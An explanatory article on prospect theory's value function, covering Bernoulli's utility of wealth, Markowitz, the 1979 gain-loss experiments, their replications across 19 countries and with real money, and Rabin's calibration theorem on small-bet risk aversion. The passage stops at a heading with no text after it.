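# Prospect theory's value function: how people value gains and losses instead of total wealth

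## What does it mean to value a gamble by wealth or by change?

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) as a replacement for expected utility theory, which economists then used both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of how people behave. Its central element is the value function, a curve that assigns a subjective value to each gain and loss, measured from a reference point that is usually what a person currently owns. The curve is steepest near the reference point, flattens as gains and losses grow, and falls faster for losses than it rises for gains.

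In expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, a person adds each possible outcome of a gamble to everything he or she already owns and compares the resulting totals, without using a reference point. The disagreement over whether people value totals or changes is older than prospect theory. Both sides start from much the same observation, that an extra coin means less when added to many coins than when added to few.

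### Gambles, utility and risk aversion

A gamble, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For example, (1,000, .50) means a 50% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability, which is 500 here.

Most people do not choose by expected value. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) describes a choice between $800 for certain and an 85% chance of $1,000. The gamble has an expected value of $850, yet a large majority take the $800. Decision theorists call this risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble of equal or higher expected value. The opposite preference is risk seeking. Either attitude can be measured by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Someone whose certainty equivalent for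 a 50% chance of $1,000 is $400 is willing to give up $100 of expected value to avoid the risk.

Expected utility theory accounts for such choices by replacing each sum of money x with its utility u(x), the subjective worth of having it. The utility of a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is then

U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and people choose the gamble with the highest U. Since the probabilities enter unchanged, a person's whole attitude to risk has to come from the shape of u. A curve is concave when it rises ever more slowly, so that a straight line between any two of its points runs below it. The expected utility of a coin flip between two amounts is the height of that line at its midpoint, while the utility of receiving the average for certain is the height of the curve above the midpoint. A person with a concave curve therefore prefers the sure average. The converse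 holds too, because someone who prefers the sure average to every gamble must have a curve that lies above all such lines. Wakker (2025), in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, credits the economist Alfred Marshall with essentially the first proof of this equivalence, in 1890.

Economists have built a lot on this result, but psychologists tended to find it strange, Wakker recounts, because it explains how people feel about chance entirely by how they feel about money. He quotes the psychologist Lola Lopes: "Risk attitude is more than the psychophysics of money." Prospect theory addresses this objection by adding separate decision weights for probabilities, but it still explains part of people's attitude to risk by a flattening curve for money.

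### Bernoulli's curve over wealth

The flattening curve goes back to 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Earlier mathematicians had agreed that a gamble is worth its expected value, whoever holds it. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket's worth depends on its owner's wealth.

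Bernoulli hypothesized that a small gain yields utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant, a tiny gain dx adds dy = b·dx/x. Summing these gains from an initial fortune a gives the logarithmic curve y = b·log(x/a). Multiplying wealth by the same factor therefore always adds the same utility, so going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Bernoulli counted a person's capacity to earn as part of their wealth. By this definition, a beggar who would give up begging only for 100 ducats has a fortune of 100. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom and values that sum more than a poorer man would.

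One of his examples applies the curve at two levels of wealth. A player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin, and so will end with either 50 or 150. The natural logarithms of these amounts are 3.912 and 5.011, and their average is 4.461, the logarithm of 86.6. Taking the bet is therefore as good as owning 86.6 ducats for certain, so it costs the player the equivalent of 13.4 ducats, even though its expected value is zero. If the player starts with 200 ducats instead, he will end with 150 or 250, which is as good as owning 193.6 for certain, and the same bet costs only 6.4. The player is risk averse in both cases because the logarithm is concave, but doubling his wealth roughly halves the cost of the bet.

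Bernoulli applied the same calculation to marine insurance. A merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. The cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles, and the expected loss is 500. By the logarithmic rule, he should insure if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles and otherwise bear the risk himself. The most famous application is to the problem now called the St. Petersburg game, which Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas had posed. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and collects one ducat if that takes one toss, two ducats if it takes two, four if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. On the logarithmic curve, it is worth about four ducats to someone who owns 100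 and about six to someone who owns 1,000. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar solution in a letter of 1728, using a square root instead of a logarithm.

In all these calculations Bernoulli adds the gain to the existing fortune before doing anything else. Kahneman and Tversky call this step asset integration and list it as one of three tenets of expected utility theory in its usual applications, beside the weighting of utilities by probabilities and the concavity of u. Formally, a person with wealth w accepts a gamble exactly when

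U(w + x₁, p₁; … ; w + xₙ, pₙ) > u(w).

A $20 bet on a coin thus becomes a choice between staying at wealth W and taking even chances of W + $20 and W − $20. In their 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky objected that hardly anyone thinks of a small bet that way. They made an exception for bets that might end in ruin, where it is natural to consider total wealth.

### From sensation to money

The case for valuing a gamble by changes in wealth draws on psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber examined the smallest differences people can detect between two weights, lines or sounds. The smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. A person who can just tell 100 grams from 103 can just tell 200 grams from about 206. Gustav Fechner, who named this regularity Weber's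 law, used it in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) to measure sensation, and concluded that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

Fechner derived his logarithmic law in two ways, and both begin from the principle that the felt dissimilarity of two stimuli depends only on their ratio. If dissimilarities along a scale also add up, the function F that turns ratios into dissimilarities must satisfy F(rs) = F(r) + F(s), and the logarithm does. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) describe these derivations in *The Fechnerian Idea* to correct the usual account, followed by the encyclopedia article *Fechner, Gustav Theodor*, that he counted just noticeable differences. In that account, each just noticeable difference is one unit of sensation and requires a stimulus increase proportional to the stimulus, so the total number of units grows as the logarithm of the stimulus.

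Bernoulli's argument assumes only that equal ratios of wealth produce equal steps in utility, which is Fechner's principle applied to money instead of weight. It doesn't require a rich man to overlook the gain of a ducat, which he can easily notice. Fechner later recognized that Bernoulli's logarithm was important to his own project.

Neither man's curve, however, treats the level a person is used to differently from any other level. That idea entered psychology with the twentieth-century psychologist Harry Helson's concept of the adaptation level, the level of brightness, loudness or temperature to which past and present experience has accustomed someone. People perceive new stimuli relative to this level, so the same object can feel hot or cold depending on the temperature to which the hand has adapted. Kahneman and Tversky extend the principle to health, prestige and wealth, and treat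 the adaptation level as a reference point. They add that as a *change* from that point grows, each further increase has less effect. It is easier to tell a 3° change in room temperature from a 6° change than a 13° change from a 16° change. Similarly, they propose that the difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200.

### Where the two curves part

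Bernoulli and prospect theory both use a curve that flattens, but they start it at different points. Bernoulli's curve starts at zero wealth and passes smoothly through a person's current wealth. Kahneman and Tversky's curve starts at the reference point and flattens in both directions.

A utility function over wealth and a value function over changes can look much alike for gains, but they curve in opposite directions for losses. Suppose someone has a fortune of 2,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Losing 200 instead of 100 lowers their utility by a further 0.054, while losing 1,200 instead of 1,100 lowers it by a further 0.118, because the extra 100 comes out of a smaller remaining fortune. Kahneman and Tversky assume instead that the step from 100 to 200 seems larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, "unless the larger loss is intolerable". Someone who feels losses this way has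 a reason to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss, but someone with Bernoulli's utility never has a reason to do so at fair odds.

Kahneman and Tversky consider a choice between owning $100,000 for certain and having even chances of owning $95,000 or $105,000. Under asset integration, the choice doesn't depend on whether people now own $95,000 or $105,000, and risk-averse people take the $100,000. Kahneman and Tversky expect the starting point to matter a great deal. Someone who owns $95,000 is choosing between a sure gain of $5,000 and an even chance of gaining $10,000 or nothing, and will tend to take the sure gain. Someone who owns $105,000 is choosing between a sure loss of $5,000 and an even chance of losing $10,000 or nothing, and will tend to gamble.

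In prospect theory, value strictly depends on both the size of a change and the level of assets from which it starts. Kahneman and Tversky compare a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the value curve for one level of assets. The curves probably become straighter as assets grow. Kahneman and Tversky still judge that a single curve is good enough for most purposes, because the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance to win 1,000 lies between 300 and 400 for most people over a wide range of wealth.

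They report no data for that range, but if it is even roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with Bernoulli's formula, which yields a certainty equivalent between 300 and 400 only for a person whose entire fortune is between 225 and 800. The sums are in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. For a fortune of 30,000, the formula gives 496, which is close to indifference to risk, and counting earning capacity as wealth would bring the figure even closer to 500. Bernoulli himself saw that when a fortune is very large relative to the stakes, his curve is almost a straight line and the old rule of expected value is good enough. The calculation is evidence against the logarithm in particular. Another concave curve over wealth could bend more sharply, but it would imply more extreme caution when the stakes are large.

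### Markowitz's utility of gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky credit the economist Harry Markowitz as the first to propose, in his 1952 paper "The Utility of Wealth", that utility depends on gains and losses instead of final assets. Markowitz was criticizing a 1948 attempt by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Friedman and Savage had kept utility as a function of wealth, but made the middle of the curve convex, so that it rises ever faster there. Georgalos, Paya and Peel (2018), in *On the Contribution of the Markowitz Model of Utility*, list the awkward consequences: a wealthy person would stake a large part of a fortune at unfair odds, and anyone on the convex stretch would sell insurance at an expected loss.

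Markowitz measured utility from customary wealth, the level a person normally has, and, as a talk summary from the Oxford Mathematical Institute notes, assumed that it has an upper and a lower bound. He had asked people informally about gambles with a one-in-ten chance. Scholten and Read, in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, relate what they preferred:

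| Choice | If the sums are gains | If the sums are losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents for certain, or a 1/10 chance of $1 | the gamble | the sure loss |
| $1 million for certain, or a 1/10 chance of $10 million | the sure gain | the gamble |

Markowitz left probabilities as they are, so the curve alone had to produce this pattern. People can prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents only if the utility of $1 is more than ten times that of 10 cents, so the curve must at first bend upwards. They can prefer a sure million to a one-in-ten chance of ten million only if the curve later flattens. For losses he drew the opposite sequence, so the curve changes its bend three times, once among the gains, once among the losses and once at zero. He also made it fall faster for losses than it rises for gains, reasoning that people generally avoid symmetric bets. In prospect theory, this asymmetry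 is called loss aversion.

Markowitz's curve differs from prospect theory's value function near zero. The value function is concave for even the smallest gains and convex for even the smallest losses. On Markowitz's curve, people seek risk over small gains and avoid it over small losses. Georgalos and colleagues write a version of his curve for a gain g as u = 1 − e^(−αg^η), with α positive and η above 1. With one illustrative set of parameters, people switch from seeking to avoiding risk at a gain of about 29 units, and from avoiding to seeking it at a loss of about 40. This version is flat at zero, where the value function is steepest.

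Later experiments support Markowitz more for gains than for losses. In the studies that Scholten and Read review, people generally became more cautious about gains as the sums grew. Prospect theory can explain this for one-in-ten chances. People overweight small probabilities, which makes a long shot attractive when the sums are small, but as the sums grow, the flattening of the value function outweighs this effect. The same shift is harder to explain at even odds, where both the value function and the decision weights favour the sure gain. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn nevertheless found in 1990 that, at even odds, their respondents tended to gamble over small gains and play safe over large ones. Losses showed no single pattern. In Scholten and Read's own studies, people who behaved alike over gains split into five groups over losses, including some who always gambled and some who never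 did.

Kahneman and Tversky also disagreed with how Markowitz used probabilities. He assigned utility to changes in wealth but still multiplied each utility by its plain probability. Under that rule, the preference between two simple gambles cannot reverse when the chance of winning each one shrinks in the same proportion.

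## What did the 1979 choice experiments show, and do they replicate?

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence that people value changes instead of totals comes from short questionnaires given to students and university faculty, mainly in Israel. Each problem described two options, and respondents marked the one they would take if they really faced the choice. Nobody won or lost any money, but the imaginary sums were often as large as a family's monthly income. The answers were anonymous, and respondents were told that there was no correct one. Each booklet contained at most a dozen problems, in varying order, and half of the versions had the left and right options swapped. Some of the problems also went to students and faculty in Stockholm and Michigan, who gave essentially the same answers.

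Kahneman and Tversky knew that imaginary choices were open to doubt, but they thought the alternatives were no better. Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot measure probabilities and utilities precisely enough for more than crude tests. Laboratory studies with real payments typically used contrived gambles for small stakes and repeated very similar problems many times. Asking about imaginary choices works if people often know what they would do and have no special reason to hide it. Kahneman and Tversky also selected the published problems to illustrate effects they had found with several sets of numbers, so the percentages may show those effects more clearly than usual.

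### Two gifts and the same final wealth

The most direct test of asset integration is a pair of problems that begin with an imaginary gift. One group answered Problem 11 and another answered Problem 12.

| | Problem 11 (70 people) | Problem 12 (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift, on top of what you own | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Gamble | 50% chance of winning 1,000 | 50% chance of losing 1,000 |
| Sure option | gain 500 | lose 500 |
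| Chose the gamble | 16% | 69% |
| Chose the sure option | 84% | 31% |

Most people avoided the gamble when it was about winning and accepted it when it was about losing. But suppose a respondent starts with wealth W and adds everything up, as asset integration requires. The gambles then lead to these final states:

- Problem 11: W + 1,000 + 1,000 = W + 2,000, or W + 1,000 + 0 = W + 1,000, with a 50% chance of each.
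- Problem 12: W + 2,000 − 0 = W + 2,000, or W + 2,000 − 1,000 = W + 1,000, with a 50% chance of each.

The sure options also lead to the same place:

- Problem 11: W + 1,000 + 500 = W + 1,500.
- Problem 12: W + 2,000 − 500 = W + 1,500.

In terms of final wealth, both groups were choosing between W + 1,500 for certain and even chances of W + 1,000 and W + 2,000. If u is the utility of wealth, preferring the sure option in Problem 11 means that

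u(W + 1,500) > ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000),

and preferring the gamble in Problem 12 means that the left side is smaller than the right. No function can satisfy both. It makes no difference whether u is concave, convex or wavy, or how rich the respondent is. Replacing the probabilities by decision weights does not help either, as long as people apply them to final wealth, because the two gambles would still be one and the same gamble.

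Nobody answered both problems, so the data do not show any one person choosing inconsistently. But if choices depended only on final wealth, about the same share of each group should have gambled. The shares differed by 53 percentage points, far more than chance would produce between two groups of about 70. And if 84% of a population would take the sure gain and 69% would gamble on the loss, at least 53% would do both.

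Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the respondents did not combine the gift with the gamble, and that people therefore attach value to changes in wealth. They called this conclusion the cornerstone of their theory. It also assumes that respondents treated the gift as already theirs and counted gains and losses from there, which would make sense of their answers. Someone who counted from their wealth before the gift would have seen only gains in both problems, either 1,500 for certain or a gamble between 1,000 and 2,000.

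### Turning gains into losses

The same reversal appears in problems without a gift. In Problem 3, 95 people chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, 3,200, but 80% of respondents took the sure 3,000. When the same sums were losses, in Problem 3′, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average.

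Kahneman and Tversky reported that, in four pairs of problems, the preference between two gambles reversed when all gains became losses of the same size. They called this the reflection effect.

| Options | Majority when the sums are gains | Majority when the sums are losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 with probability .80 | 80% chose 3,000 | 92% chose 4,000 |
| 3,000 with probability .25, or 4,000 with probability .20 | 65% chose 4,000 | 58% chose 3,000 |
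| 3,000 with probability .90, or 6,000 with probability .45 | 86% chose 3,000 | 92% chose 6,000 |
| 3,000 with probability .002, or 6,000 with probability .001 | 73% chose 6,000 | 70% chose 3,000 |

The 58% in the second row is the only majority that could easily be due to chance. In the last row, where the chances are tiny, most people go for the bigger prize and avoid the bigger loss, so reflection does not always turn caution over gains into boldness over losses. In the theory, this happens because of how people weight small probabilities.

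Reflection is evidence against one popular explanation of caution, that people like a high expected value and dislike variance, the spread of possible outcomes. Such a person might well take a sure gain of 3,000, which has no variance, over a gamble worth 3,200 on average. The same person should also take a sure loss of 3,000 over a gamble that loses 3,200 on average, because the sure loss has both the better expected value and the smaller variance, but only 8% of participants did. Kahneman and Tversky inferred that certainty makes gains more desirable and losses more aversive, rather than being attractive in general.

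Kahneman and Tversky also cite an older result by Williams. His subjects were indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. They were also indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 200 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. In both cases the sure amount is halfway between the gamble's two outcomes, but the subjects needed a 65% chance of the better outcome to gamble when they could keep what they had, and only a 20% chance when the alternative was a sure loss.

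A utility of final wealth could explain reflection, but only if every respondent's utility curve, rich or poor, changed from convex to concave at their current wealth. Each person would then gamble on losses and play safe on gains. Even this coincidence couldn't explain the answers to the gift problems, because the two choices involve the same levels of final wealth.

### Ignoring what the options share

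Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect the gift because they often simplify choices by ignoring what the options have in common and comparing only the differences. The same choice can often be divided into common and distinctive parts in more than one way, and different divisions can lead to different preferences, which is known as the isolation effect.

They demonstrated it for probabilities with Problem 10, a two-stage game. The first stage gives a 75% chance that the game ends with nothing and a 25% chance of going on. Anyone who goes on receives either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but has to choose between them before the game begins. The overall chance of winning is therefore .25 × 1 = .25 for the 3,000 and .25 × .80 = .20 for the 4,000. These are the same odds and prizes as in the second row of the table above, where 65% chose the 4,000. In the two-stage version,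 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, almost the same result as in Problem 3, as if the first stage weren't there.

The two versions do differ in one respect. In the game, a player who fails to reach the second stage wins nothing with either choice, so the 4,000 option can never win when the 3,000 option would have lost. In the simple version, the two gambles are independent. Standard decision theory ignores this difference because it assumes that only the probabilities of the final states matter. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that it may matter to investors. Suppose investors lose their capital if a venture fails, but can choose between a fixed return and a share of the earnings if it succeeds. The fixed return looks certain once they set aside the risk of failure, so it should attract them more than an ordinary risky investment with the same odds and payoffs.

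Both options include the gift, just as both options in the game share its first stage. A person's existing wealth is also common to both options. If people ignore what the options share, they will ignore their wealth in nearly every choice they face and consider only gains and losses.

### The replication in 19 countries

Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original study's 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They left out two problems about holidays, which might appeal differently in different countries, and a long one about insurance, which might have tested reading comprehension. They scaled the sums to local household incomes, so 2,000 Israeli pounds became $4,000 for Americans. Every participant answered all 17 problems online, in random order, and the money was again hypothetical.

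In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 items gave the same result as in 1979, including one on which neither the original nor the new respondents had a clear preference. The exception was the choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, where 65% of the original respondents chose the larger prize, compared with 51% of the new ones. The contrasts, which compare two related problems, matter more for the theory, and 12 of 13 replicated. When each item was analyzed separately in each country, 77% of the effects were smaller than the original, as one would expect when a large study follows several small ones. A third of the participants said they had heard of loss aversion, but this made little difference to their choices.

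The contrast between the two gift problems replicated in all 19 countries, and so did the isolation effect in the two-stage game. In the pooled data, most people also chose the sure gain in one gift problem and the gamble over the sure loss in the other, as in 1979. This is strong evidence that the original result wasn't specific to the sample of about 140 people in Israel.

Reflection did worst, with a replication rate of 73%. That figure is an average over five contrasts with very different results:

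| Options, first as gains and then as losses | Countries where the contrast replicated |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 with probability .80 | 19 of 19 |
| 3,000 with probability .90, or 6,000 with probability .45 | 19 of 19 |
| 3,000 with probability .002, or 6,000 with probability .001 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 for certain, or 5,000 with probability .001 | 12 of 19 |
| 3,000 with probability .25, or 4,000 with probability .20 | 3 of 19 |

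For the last pair, people split almost evenly on both gains and losses, so there was hardly any preference to reverse. Two of the other weak results involve chances of one or two in a thousand. Reflection appeared everywhere with likely outcomes, which matter most for the shape of the value function.

### Do majorities hide individuals?

Majorities for opposite options in two problems don't prove that most people made both choices. If 60% take the sure option in the first problem and 60% take the gamble in the second, as few as 20% may have done both. Kahneman and Tversky reported how many individuals gave both majority answers for only one pair of problems. Their figure of 61% is too low if the same 72 people answered both problems, because the majorities were 82% and 83%, so at least 65% must have given both answers.

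Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, examined individuals' choices. They recruited Americans from an online work platform, hoping for a wider range of numerical ability than among university students. Of these, 346 answered 16 of the 1979 problems, which they grouped into nine paradoxes, patterns of choice that conflict with expected utility theory. Another 1,287 people answered one problem each, and the majority choices were the same in both groups. The whole sample clearly reproduced the original pair of majority choices for only two of the nine paradoxes. No individual showed all nine. The most common number was two, and more than half of the participants showed three or fewer.

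The gift problems were among the failures. Of the 346 people who answered both, about 20% gambled on the gain and 34% gambled on the loss. The shift was in the predicted direction, but most people still accepted the sure loss. By Millroth and colleagues' count, only 25% of individuals showed the reversal, whereas the 1979 majorities imply at least 53%. The researchers then noticed that they had always shown the options in the same left-to-right order, so they ran a second study with 199 new participants, half of whom saw the order reversed. The share who gambled was again higher for the loss than for the gain, by about ten percentage points in both orders.

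Most participants took the safer option both times, and the least numerate did so most often. Millroth and colleagues suggest that people who find it hard to combine probabilities and sums fall back on a simple rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome or making it as unlikely as possible. The paradoxes that prospect theory explains by decision weights became more common as scores on a four-question numeracy test rose, but those it explains by the value function did not. The top-scoring group had only eight members, though, and none of them showed the gift reversal.

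Millroth and colleagues concede that their criterion is strict. A majority can disappear because the numbers suit a population less well, and more generous gambles might have restored the original pair of majorities. They reject the looser criterion of any shift in the predicted direction because some people will always behave as almost any theory predicts. This objection seems too strong for the gift problems. A theory based on final wealth predicts no shift, so a reliable shift of even ten points counts against it. The study also left out Problem 3′, the clearest case of reflection.

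Ruggeri et al. replied that the disagreement is mostly illusory. Both teams found weaker effects in similar directions, and where the earlier study missed an effect, its results fell within the range seen across countries. The new participants were probably better with numbers, since at least 41% in every country had been to university, while nearly three quarters of the American sample had scored low in numeracy. The new participants also showed more of the paradoxes, most commonly five, although the new study made 13 comparisons and the old one nine. Recruitment seems to have mattered too, since all 13 contrasts replicated among participants the researchers recruited directly, but two of the reflection contrasts failed among the quarter who came from a paid online platform.

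Ruggeri et al. also sorted each participant's pairs of answers by the theory that could explain them. Prospect theory could explain 91% of pairs and expected utility theory about 44%. But random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time, because two problems with two options each allow four patterns of answers, and prospect theory is compatible with three of them. The pattern that only prospect theory could explain is better evidence. It appeared in 47% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

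Nilsson and Juslin, who worked on the 2019 study, were not persuaded by the replication. In *Replications will not help*, they argued that a typical person shows little more than half of the expected paradoxes, and that simulated groups can reproduce the 1979 majorities even when their members follow rules other than prospect theory's. They also cited large studies in which choices between money lotteries did not reveal stable attitudes to risk. In their view, such choices mostly measure how well people handle numbers. They added that the 2020 results were strongest in the best-educated countries.

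The last claim is doubtful. In Sweden, which had the smallest share of university-educated participants (42%), 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, while only ten did in Bulgaria, where the share was 82%. The argument about individuals is stronger, but it matters more for some parts of prospect theory than for others. A person who takes the sure option in both gift problems may be adding up final wealth, or may be counting gains and losses and disliking risk in both, and the answers do not show which. They do show that many people are not risk seeking over even-chance losses, so the convex curve for losses describes a tendency that not everyone shares.

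### Real money

All the choices so far were imaginary. Laury and Holt (2005), in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*, compared imaginary and real payments with 253 participants at Georgia State University. Each person faced a list of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of winning each lottery's larger sum rose from zero to 90% down the list. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the safer lottery five times, so choosing it more often indicates risk aversion and less often indicates risk seeking. Participants also faced a second list with the same sums as losses. The experimenters first let them earn about $43 in another task so that they had real money to lose.

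With imaginary payments, 26% of participants were risk averse over gains and risk seeking over losses, the most common combination. With real payments, only 13% were, and the most common combination was risk aversion over both. When Laury and Holt multiplied the sums by 15, so that people could lose more than $100, the shares fell to 19% with imaginary payments and 9% with real ones, with 32 people in each condition. For the small real stakes, people were still cautious about gains but close to neutral about losses. They made 5.9 safe choices on average over gains and 5.2 over losses, a statistically significant difference.

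These shares depend heavily on how we classify people who made exactly five safe choices. If all of them count in prospect theory's favour, reflection rises to 45% for small real stakes and 56% for large ones. Whether the stakes were imaginary was also not the only influence on people's choices. In two extra sessions, people who had just earned about $132 in real money made imaginary choices between large sums, and their caution over gains disappeared. Unlike Problem 3 and the gift problems, the lists included almost no choices with a certain outcome, so the special appeal of sure gains and dread of sure losses could have little effect.

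Two earlier studies with real money resemble the gift problems more closely. According to Laury and Holt, Colin Camerer (1989) and Battalio, Kagel and Jiranyakul (1990) gave people a larger payment before the choices about losses, so that final wealth was the same as in the choices about gains. For example, a lottery that paid $20 or nothing could become a $20 payment followed by a lottery that lost $20 or nothing. One option was typically a sure sum. In both studies people tended to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, but only about half reversed their choices, fewer than the original problems would suggest.

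Laury and Holt offer another explanation for these results. The larger payment may itself have made people bolder, as gifts of candy and money do in some experiments. The same could be true of Problem 12, where the imaginary gift is twice as large as in Problem 11. A utility of final wealth still could not explain the choices, because under it a gift makes no difference once the final states are equal. But the gift problems would be weaker evidence that the value curve is convex for losses, since people might gamble because they feel they are playing with someone else's money.

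## Can the curvature of utility over wealth explain caution about small bets?

Caution about small bets provides another argument against the idea that people judge outcomes by their final wealth. Many people would refuse a coin toss that costs them $100 on tails and pays them $110 on heads. Expected utility theory attributes this refusal, like all caution about risk, to a concave utility curve over wealth. In "Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem" (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person's curve bends enough to make them refuse this bet at every level of wealth, it also makes them refuse bets that hardly anyone would turn down.

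### Deriving the theorem

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple derivation. Suppose someone has a concave utility of wealth u and refuses the bet at every wealth w above $100. The utility of winning then cannot exceed the utility of what they might lose:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Let u′ stand for marginal utility, the slope of the curve, which measures what one more dollar is worth. On a concave curve the slope never rises. Each of the 110 dollars gained is therefore worth at least as much as a dollar at the top of that stretch, so the left side is at least 110·u′(w + 110). Each of the 100 dollars lost is worth at most as much as a dollar at the bottom of that stretch, so the right side is at most 100·u′(w − 100). It follows that

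u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11)·u′(w − 100).

These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every $210 gained. Each drop is small, but they compound. If this person became $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now.

The compounding puts a ceiling on the utility of any gain. The first $210 adds at most 210·u′(w), the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. Even an infinite gain therefore adds at most

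210·u′(w)·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210·11·u′(w) = 2,310·u′(w).

For losses the steps run the other way, and each $210 lost hurts at least a tenth more than the one before. A loss of $1,680 takes eight steps and costs at least

210·u′(w)·(1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400·u′(w).

This is more than any gain can add. The person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion.

Rabin's published figures are even stronger. Someone who always refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for any gain. Similarly, someone who always refuses to risk $10 for $11 must refuse to risk $100 for any gain. These results are stronger because Rabin compares the utility of whole ranges of money instead of the slopes at their ends. By this method, each further $110 of gains adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the $110 before it.

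The theorem doesn't assume any particular formula for utility, so it covers every concave curve, including those that bend more sharply than Bernoulli's. Its conclusion fails for his logarithm only because the logarithm violates the premise. A person with logarithmic utility accepts the $100 bet once their wealth exceeds $1,100.

### A kink that moves with the person

A value function over changes can explain the same refusal without the absurd consequences. Suppose a gain of x has value x and a loss of x has value −2x, in line with common estimates of loss aversion. The $100 bet is then worth ½·110 − ½·200 = −45, so the person refuses it. But they will risk $1,680 if the possible gain exceeds $3,360. This function has no curvature, only a kink at the reference point, where the slope changes abruptly.

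The caution doesn't compound because the kink moves with the person's wealth. Someone who becomes $210 richer soon counts gains and losses from the new level, and the next dollar gained is worth as much as before. A utility curve over wealth could also have a kink, but it would stay in one place and explain the refusal only near that level of wealth. To explain refusals at every level, the curve would have to keep getting flatter as wealth rises, and the theorem would apply again.

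Rabin proposed loss aversion as the explanation for caution about small bets, but his proof only rules out a concave utility of final wealth as the explanation. Other researchers attribute this caution to the imprecise way people perceive sums of money.

### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

The easiest part of the argument to attack is its premise that a person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth. Nobody has observed anyone doing this, and the economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano argued that no reasonable expected utility maximizer would. If people's aversion to risking a given *share* of their wealth is moderate and stable, their aversion to risking a given sum shrinks towards zero as they grow richer, so at some point they will accept the $100 bet.

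Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, reply that the theorem needs only a much narrower range of wealth than Rabin used. In Rabin's example, people refuse the bet at all wealth levels below $300,000, which implies that someone with $290,000 would not risk $2,000 to win $12 million. Safra and Segal assume refusal over a range of only $20,000, and it is much harder to argue that ordinary people would change their minds about a $100 bet within that range. At the bottom of the range, the person must refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. They must also refuse to pay four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million.

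Andersen and colleagues (2018) matched Danes' risky choices with data on their individual wealth and found only a weak relation between wealth and risk aversion. The study compared different people, so the premise about a single person is still an inference: if people somewhat richer than you usually refuse the bet, you would probably refuse it too if you were that much richer.

Other experimenters tested the premise by giving the same people choices at different prize levels. They offered 41 students in Germany sure sums between €3,000 and €110,000, or gambles with an even chance of somewhat less or somewhat more. Through an arrangement with a casino, the students had a small chance of playing for real money. Two groups of students in India faced similar choices for up to 6,000 rupees, at a time when 50 rupees was a day's salary for them. In all three groups, most people took the sure sum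 at each level tested, although the gambles had higher expected values. In a theory of final wealth, it makes no difference whether someone already owns €50,000 or can have it for certain, so these choices are enough for the theorem to apply.

Even allowing for errors in people's choices, the curvature of utility over wealth can't plausibly explain caution about small bets. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) extends Rabin's result to people who choose with some randomness, and again finds that choices over small stakes lead to implausible predictions for larger ones.

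### Utility of income

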